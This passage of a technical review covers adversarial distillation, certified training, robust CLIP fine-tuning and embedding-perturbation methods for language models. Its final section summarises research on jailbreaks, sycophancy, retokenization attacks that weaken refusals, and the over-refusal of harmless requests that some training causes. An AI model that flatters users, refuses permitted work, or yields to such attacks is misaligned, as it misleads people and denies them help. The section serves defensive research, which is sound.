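Lee and Chung also describe the teachers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as poor, but the results only partly support this. On CIFAR-100, three of the six earlier distillation methods beat TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, all six did, by 4 to 9 points. The evidence that a strong teacher can be worse than none comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

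### Images that a student cannot learn robustly

Low entropy and attacks that do not transfer help identify a poor teacher, but they do not explain why its confidence harms the student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the harm to a particular group of training images.

For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six methods (Mądry's, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers) with ten random seeds each. They took each network's checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy and tested it on every training image under a ten-step PGD attack. They called an image robustly unlearnable for that architecture if all 60 networks failed on it, and learnable if all 60 succeeded.

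| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

(The paper lists the same two WideResNet-34-10 totals for CIFAR-100, although the counts for the individual methods differ, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. The trend doesn't depend on it.)

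About a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for a ResNet-18. Wrong labels cannot explain most of these cases, since larger networks learn many of the images. The number of unlearnable images for a ResNet-18 also rises with the attack's perturbation size, from 38 at ε = 2/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. The choice of teacher matters less when fewer images are unlearnable. The robust accuracies of students trained with four different teachers differed by at most two points at 2/255, but by almost 14 at 8/255.

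"Unlearnable" describes these images at the peak of training, because a network that trains for longer can still memorise them. Lee and Chung showed this by shuffling the labels of the 5,217 images and training a ResNet-18 with Mądry's method, which still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on them. Robust accuracy on test images rose and fell almost exactly as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did much more damage. This network therefore seems to learn almost nothing generalisable from the correct labels of the unlearnable images.

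In another experiment, they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. Overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images under Mądry's method and distillation from the *Generated Data* WideResNet-28-10. With the LTD teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable. Robust training accuracy also stayed below 100%, which suggests that the student did not memorise the unlearnable images.

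### A two-layer model

Lee and Chung also proved that this kind of failure occurs in a simplified setting with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of several patches, which are vectors with d entries. One patch contains the signal and the rest contain random noise. There are two possible signal directions, u and v, at right angles to each other:

- in a learnable example, the signal patch is αyu;
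- in an unlearnable example, it is αyv.

The signal has strength α. The student's output is the sum of (w · patch)³ over all its filters w and all patches. Every filter must be orthogonal to v, so the student cannot detect a signal in that direction. During training, the attack changes only the signal patch, and in a learnable example it reduces the signal's strength from α to α − ε.

Both teachers classify learnable examples with high confidence. On unlearnable examples, the "good" teacher outputs zero, which gives the two classes equal probability. The "bad" teacher detects v and classifies these examples correctly and with high confidence. It is the more capable network, and is called "bad" only because it teaches this student poorly.

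The first theorem concerns adversarial training with true labels:

- without unlearnable examples, the student's robust test error approaches zero;
- with a small number of them, its robust test error is at least about ½.

The second theorem shows the same split for distillation when the training data include unlearnable examples. The student's error approaches zero with the good teacher and is at least about ½ with the bad one. Both theorems hold with high probability and concern the error on new learnable examples. An error of ½ is no better than guessing, even though the student has learned the signal u in every case.

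**The proof idea.** The proof follows the gradient of the loss through training. Let f be the student's output on the attacked input, t the teacher's output, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's margin yf is

σ(yf) − σ(yt)

This is the two-class form of q − p, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logits. With true labels, 1 replaces σ(yt).

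1. The student first learns u. Its margin on learnable examples grows, σ(yf) approaches the target, and these examples stop contributing much to the updates.
2. On an unlearnable example, the student's output is still close to zero, so σ(yf) is about ½. A confident teacher has σ(yt) close to 1, which leaves a gradient of about −½.
3. The student cannot raise its margin through v, so the gradient acts on the noise patches. Each update strengthens a filter's response to the noise in proportion to the square of its current response. The change always favours the example's label, so it accumulates and speeds up until the student has memorised the noise.
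4. At test time, an attacker can add a small amount of the memorised noise pattern to a new input and overpower the signal from u.

With the good teacher, σ(yt) is exactly ½, so the gradient in step 2 is close to zero. If the student's output drifts, the gradient pushes it back. By the time the bad teacher's student has memorised the noise, the good teacher's student still has noise responses near their initial size.

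Something similar to the theorem's outcome happens in real networks. Lee and Chung found that a ResNet-18 trained with Mądry's method was robust at its peak, but not at the end of training, on 10.2% of test images. The final network still classified over 95% of these images correctly without an attack, so it had kept the useful signal and lost only its resistance to small changes.

However, the theorems assume that the student cannot detect v, which is the most important part of the explanation. The counts for different architectures suggest that small networks miss some robust features, but nobody has isolated a feature like v in a photograph. The test examples also never contain v, so the theoretical model leaves out any benefit from learning it.

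The theorems' conditions are far from those of CIFAR-10. The proof requires d to be at least of the order of N², where N is the number of training examples, and allows only about log d unlearnable examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, and thousands of unlearnable images. Lee and Chung's simulation didn't meet the requirement on d either, with d = 100 and N = 200, but it still reproduced the predicted behaviour. The mechanism may therefore apply more widely than the theorems.

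One of their experiments shows why this distinction matters. They trained a ResNet-18 with Mądry's method and used its best and last checkpoints as teachers for new ResNet-18s. The best checkpoint reduced overfitting in the student, while the last made it worse. Teacher and student had the same architecture and training data, so the teacher cannot have detected features that the student could not represent. The last checkpoint was probably confident because it had memorised the difficult images. Its confidence would still produce the harmful gradient in step 2, but for a different reason from the one in the theorem.

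### The entropy criterion

The theory suggests choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images its student cannot learn. Training 60 networks to find these images would take too much compute, so Lee and Chung use the training images that a single adversarially trained network gets wrong at its peak performance. They attack these images, give them to each candidate teacher, and choose the teacher whose predictions have the highest average entropy.

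Across 19 public CIFAR-10 models, the average entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, whether the reference network was trained with Mądry's method or TRADES. The teacher's clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors. Unlike the share of transferable images, the average entropy can be computed without distilling a student from every candidate teacher.

Some of the 19 models are related, so they provide fewer than 19 independent cases. Three come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, two are LTD networks, two are Bartoldson's, and one is a modified version of Bartoldson's largest network. Teachers from the same source may share other properties that affect the student.

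High entropy alone is also not enough. A teacher that gave every image equal probabilities would have the maximum entropy of 2.30 and teach nothing. The criterion excludes such a teacher only because Lee and Chung first restrict the candidates to models more robust than the student could become through ordinary adversarial training. Under the theory, a good teacher must also be confident about learnable images. Softening every label equally is not enough, since Zi's RSLAD student still overfitted when trained on smoothed labels.

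Lee and Chung then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher, the WideResNet-70-16 from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, has 66.10% robust accuracy and an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. The high-entropy teacher, the LTD WideResNet-34-20, has 57.71% robust accuracy and an average entropy of 1.882 on the same images. The AutoAttack figures are from the last epoch. Each peak PGD-20 figure is the final accuracy plus the reported late drop.

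| Method | AutoAttack, low entropy | AutoAttack, high entropy | Peak PGD-20, low entropy | Peak PGD-20, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 49.55% | 54.54% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 49.63% | 53.61% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 47.68% | 54.61% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 50.23% | 56.91% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 51.39% | 57.80% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 49.69% | 55.50% |

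Every method did better with the less robust teacher, by almost ten points on average under AutoAttack. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method, since the best method with the more robust, low-entropy teacher scored well below the worst method with the less robust one.

Under PGD-20, the average gap was 12.5 points at the last epoch but 5.8 at the peak. Late overfitting therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the last-epoch gap, and early stopping could recover that part. This comparison cannot show how much of the remaining 5.8 points comes from the teachers' entropy, because it covers only two teachers, which also differ in size, training data and training loss.

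### Early-stopped and softened teachers

The same two researchers wrote both papers, took most of their teachers from the same public collection, and trained students on similar schedules. Maroto's and Seguin's results support part of their account, since overtrained teachers also produced less robust students in those studies. However, neither study examined which training images cause the harm.

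If overconfidence is the cause, raising the temperature of the teacher's predictions might help. Lee and Chung's experiment with mixed labels made a good teacher more confident, rather than making a poor one less confident. Goldblum's temperature tests with ARD do not settle the question, because they softened the student's predictions as well as the teacher's, and because the teacher was a TRADES network, not one of the highly confident models that later proved to be poor teachers.

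LTD softens only the teacher's predictions, but its teacher is an ordinary network. The two robust networks trained with LTD are among the best teachers in Lee and Chung's comparison, and training on softened labels may have made them uncertain about difficult images.

A single temperature would affect learnable images too. Suppose there are two classes, and a confident teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.9999 on a learnable image and 0.99 on an unlearnable one. At a temperature of 4, these become about 0.91 and 0.76. The target for the unlearnable image is now noticeably less certain, as the theory recommends, but the target for the learnable image is weaker as well. The best temperature would have to balance the two effects and would probably differ between teachers.

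## Certified training, vision-language models and language models

Attacks can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a certificate proves that no permitted change to an image can alter the network's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier can produce this proof. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

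Adversarial training produces networks that are very hard to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer network against ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255 it had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier with ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255 the figures were 41.62% and 0.0%. These networks may well be robust on many more images, but proving this can take time exponential in the network's size.

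One early way around this used TRADES with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and predicts the most common class. If that class leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that small changes to the image cannot change the prediction, although the guarantee holds only with high probability because the noisy copies are a random sample. Zhang and colleagues reported 62.6% certified accuracy at radius 2/255 and 78.7% clean accuracy. The best competing method in their comparison had lower certified accuracy, at 60.8%, but higher clean accuracy, at 82.1%.

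### Interval bounds

More recent methods train the network so that a verifier can check its robustness. Most use interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel value with the range it may take under attack and computes the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. In a linear layer, the half-width of an output's range is the sum of its inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of the weight on that input.

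The ranges are valid but often too wide. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ each vary between −1 and 1, one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds these together. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. IBP treats the two intermediate values as independent, each between −2 and 2, and gives a range from −4 to 4. The error grows with depth unless training keeps it small.

At the last layer, IBP gives a lower bound on the true class's lead over each wrong class. For example, if the true class has a logit between 1.0 and 3.0 and the only other class has one between −0.5 and 0.6, the lead is at least 0.4, which proves the image safe. The IBP loss is the cross-entropy at this lower bound, here log(1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.51. The true worst-case loss is at most the IBP loss and at least the loss at an image found by PGD.

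Training on the IBP loss alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, so newer methods mix it with an adversarial loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

loss = (1 − α) · CE( student(x′), y ) + α · IBP loss

### Distillation with a certified loss

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* replaces the true label in the first term with a robust teacher's soft label. The method, AD-CERT, minimises

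loss = (1 − α) · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x′) ) + α · IBP loss

The first term is the ARD penalty at temperature 1. The teacher is a frozen, adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer architecture as the student, and x′ comes from a PGD attack on the student. The IBP loss still uses the true label, so the teacher affects only the first term, which does not help make the network verifiable.

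One argument for the soft label is that it gives the student a finite target, as in ARD. If the teacher predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the gap between the student's first two logits should be log(0.70/0.25), or about 1.03. With a soft label, however, the KL term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The table compares AD-CERT with other methods. CC-Dist is De Palma's distillation method, and SortNet is an architecture whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs.

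| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255, clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255, clean | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |
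| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% | 25.69% | 18.18% |

The comparison with MTL-IBP is the closest test of the soft label, which adds 0.4 to 0.7 points of certified accuracy. Over three seeds at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% with a spread of 0.15 points and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90, so AD-CERT's lead is smaller than MTL-IBP's spread. SortNet, which uses no distillation, is well ahead of all the other methods at 8/255.

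The teacher's robustness matters less than in ordinary adversarial distillation. At 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with one trained on clean images lowered certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%. Giving the teacher x′ instead of x lowered it to 35.03%. Training the student on adversarial images matters far more. Without the IBP loss, a student that matched the teacher only on clean images had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.64% for one that matched it on x′.

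CC-Dist penalises the squared distance, rather than a KL divergence, between the student's features just before the last layer and the teacher's features for the clean image. The student's features are represented by an interval that extends from their values on x′ towards the IBP bounds, and the penalty uses whichever end is further from the teacher's features. At 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy over six runs from 79.83% to 81.59% and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one point and left certified accuracy about the same.

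The AD-CERT experiments also compare the two methods directly, using the same teacher, training code and verifier. CC-Dist had 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, 5.4 points less than AD-CERT, but both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist's result in De Palma's own experiments is almost five points higher than this, so most of the gap probably comes from tuning or the choice of teacher. Overall, matching probabilities seems to give slightly more certified accuracy, while matching features seems to give about two points more clean accuracy.

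Certification still lowers clean accuracy and takes a long time. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student had 53.69% clean accuracy, almost 20 points below its teacher's. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%, less than a point above its certified accuracy, so a better verifier could raise the latter only slightly. Verifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 took about three days.

### How CLIP classifies images

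CLIP is a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. Its image encoder turns an image into a vector, and a separate network, the text encoder, does the same for text. Training moved the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

CLIP can therefore classify images into classes that nobody trained it to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "This is a photo of a cat", and CLIP compares the image with every caption. If f(x) is the image vector and g(tᵢ) is the vector for caption i, the probability of class i is

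pᵢ = exp( cos(f(x), g(tᵢ)) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(f(x), g(tⱼ)) / τ )

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a temperature. With τ = 0.01, cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0003. If an attack lowers the first cosine by 0.02 and raises the second by the same amount, the first two probabilities become 0.27 and 0.73, so a very small movement of the image vector can change the predicted class.

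The KL penalties used for ordinary classifiers apply unchanged to CLIP's class probabilities. However, adversarial training on one dataset reduces CLIP's accuracy on others. TeCoA (2022) fine-tunes the image encoder with cross-entropy on adversarial images. Fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet with this method lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy across 16 test datasets from 59.98% to 46.99%.

### Tying the fine-tuned model to the original

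Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep a frozen copy of the original CLIP as a second reference. Their method, PMG-AFT, minimises

loss = CE( tuned(x′), y ) + α · KL( tuned(x′) ‖ original(x′) ) + β · KL( tuned(x′) ‖ tuned(x) )

with α = β = 1. The last term is a consistency penalty like the one in TRADES, but with the adversarial prediction first. The middle term resembles distillation, except that the teacher is not robust and receives the attacked image. PGD builds x′ against the tuned model, so the original may still classify it correctly, but nothing ensures this.

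Adding the terms one at a time shows that they have different effects. The figures are averages over the 16 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255.

| Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on x′ (TeCoA) | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the KL term to the original model | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both KL terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The term that keeps the model close to the original model restored 11.3 points of clean accuracy but added only 1.5 points of robust accuracy. Adding the consistency penalty then raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, which is the usual trade-off. Replacing KL with a Euclidean distance between outputs gave 48.21% clean and 27.23% robust accuracy, though the two losses have different scales and may need different weights.

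Ten-step PGD greatly overstates the robustness of all these models. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT's average fell from 31.95% to 17.91%, TeCoA's from 26.96% to 10.33% and the original CLIP's from 17.38% to 1.74%. PMG-AFT kept its lead, but the perturbation limit was one eighth of the one usually used for CIFAR-10.

### Later methods for CLIP

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, give the frozen model the clean image instead and weight the penalty as ARoW does:

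loss = CE( tuned(x′), y ) + 2 · KL( tuned(x′) ‖ original(x) ) · ( 1 − p(y|x′) ) + ‖ f_tuned(x′) − f_original(x′) ‖₂

Here p(y|x′) is the tuned model's probability for the true class. The last term compares image vectors and is not a KL divergence.

They argue for putting the adversarial prediction first because this order heavily penalises probability on a class that the clean prediction almost ruled out. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and an attack moves 0.40 of probability from class 1 to either class 2 or class 3.

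| Prediction on x′ | KL(clean‖adversarial) | KL(adversarial‖clean) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| (0.50, 0.09, 0.41) | 0.49 | 1.23 |

Moving the probability to the implausible third class instead of the second multiplies the penalty by 2.3 in their order and by 1.3 in the TRADES order. But a larger penalty does not always mean a larger gradient. With two classes, if the true class has probability 0.99 in the reference and 0.01 on x′, the gradient on the adversarial logit has magnitude 0.98 in the TRADES order but only 0.09 in the reverse order. The cross-entropy term, whose gradient on the same logit has magnitude 0.99, has to correct these worst failures.

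The next table gives averages over 15 datasets at ε = 1/255. CAW is the method of Naghavian and Tavassolipour. FARE matches the tuned model's image vectors on attacked images to the original model's vectors on clean images, without using labels or KL.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.77% | 0.09% |
| TeCoA | 44.15% | 27.23% |
| FARE | 60.39% | 20.30% |
| PMG-AFT | 47.28% | 31.55% |
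| CAW | 53.75% | 33.51% |

CAW beats PMG-AFT by two points under AutoAttack and by 6.5 points on clean images. FARE stays closest to the original CLIP on clean images but is much less robust. CAW's lead over PMG-AFT shrinks under stronger attacks. Over 100-step PGD at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, CAW averages 19.53% and PMG-AFT 19.27%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. On Tiny ImageNet, PMG-AFT has 67.11% clean accuracy and 44.26% accuracy under AutoAttack here, but the original paper reported 46.87% clean accuracy and, at the same ε, 13.39% under AutoAttack. Naghavian and Tavassolipour took the results for the older methods from a third paper instead of retraining them, so differences in training may account for part of CAW's lead.

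Two papers question other parts of the procedure. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks built from plain similarity scores may fail when CLIP compares the image with richer descriptions of each class. It uses these richer descriptions to generate the training attacks and reports better zero-shot robustness across 16 datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of robustness to the practice of fine-tuning on a classification dataset, which differs greatly from CLIP's original training.

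### Perturbing word embeddings

An attacker can shift a pixel by 1/255, but text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so gradient steps do not lead from one valid sentence to another. However, a language model's first layer turns each token into a vector of continuous numbers called an embedding, which researchers can perturb with the same gradient methods they use on pixels. The perturbed vectors usually match no real token, so a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to changes of wording.

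Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used this approach to reduce overfitting when fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset. For classification tasks, their penalty is the symmetric KL divergence

maximum over permitted x′ of [ KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ) + KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

where x is the sequence of embeddings and no entry may change by more than 10⁻⁵. In the three-class example from the start, it is 0.229 + 0.319 = 0.548. The attack starts from slight random noise and takes a single gradient step. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that virtual adversarial training and TRADES had used similar penalties.

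SMART's second penalty compares the model's predictions on unaltered text with those from a running average of its earlier weights on the same text. This stops fine-tuning from changing the model too quickly. The table shows accuracy with BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, on MNLI (393,000 training examples) and RTE (2,500). In both tasks, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another.

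| Training | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the adversarial penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| SMART without the running-average penalty | 85.4% | 71.2% |

On RTE, either penalty alone gives nearly the whole gain. On MNLI, the adversarial penalty does most of the work.

These accuracies are on ordinary text. The closest thing to a robustness test was ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. SMART raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a larger model, from 53.7% to 57.1%. It lost 1.4 points on the first of the three rounds of questions and gained 5.9 on the third. People wrote the questions to fool other models, not the one trained with SMART, so the result shows better generalisation to hard examples rather than resistance to an attacker.

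Models that generate text need a different version of the penalty because there are far too many possible answers to sum over. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) computes a KL divergence for each token of the answer. The method perturbs the instruction embeddings to lower the model's reward, and trains the model to bring the resulting predictions closer to those for the clean prompt. A stop-gradient keeps the clean predictions fixed.

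### Consistency between prompts

Other methods alter the text itself, without a gradient search. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) addresses two failures of language models. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. In both cases the model behaves well on a clean prompt but badly on a wrapped one, which surrounds the same request with misleading text.

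They compare two losses, and neither is a KL divergence. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced in 2024, first has the model answer the clean prompt. It then trains the model to give the same answer a to the wrapped prompt:

loss = −log p( a | wrapped prompt )

BCT uses cross-entropy on a sampled answer. If training used many random answers to each prompt, the average loss would equal a KL divergence between the two distributions of answers plus a constant. But BCT trains on the sampled text and never compares the probabilities of the alternatives. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues also kept only examples where the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one, so the targets were not a random sample of the model's responses.

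Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's internal activations h on the two prompts:

loss = average of ‖ h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖²

The average covers all layers and the shared tokens at the end of both prompts. The clean activations h₀ come from the initial model, with a stop-gradient. Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by copying the clean activations into the model as it processed a wrapped prompt. With the copying, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it.

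BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT was much better at reducing jailbreaks. On ClearHarm, one of two test sets, it cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The next table gives the average attack success rate over both test sets, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model still answered.

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
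|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT made the model refuse more harmless requests, which is comparable to the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. The harmless test sets have only 191 prompts in total. The prompts were chosen to look harmful, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be lower.

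A model can learn to answer consistently without its activations becoming more consistent. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts grew. Activation consistency training (ACT) hardly lowered the BCT loss.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, train language models to respond consistently when the same prompt is split into tokens in different ways. A model normally splits a text in one standard way, but many other splits spell the same text, and some of them weaken its refusals. The training made models from three families more robust to attacks that use these splits, with some loss of benchmark accuracy. Protection against other kinds of attack depended on the training objective.

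None of these losses measures whether the answer to the clean prompt is good, so a language model can learn to be consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data to prevent this. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models deliberately built to study such faults.
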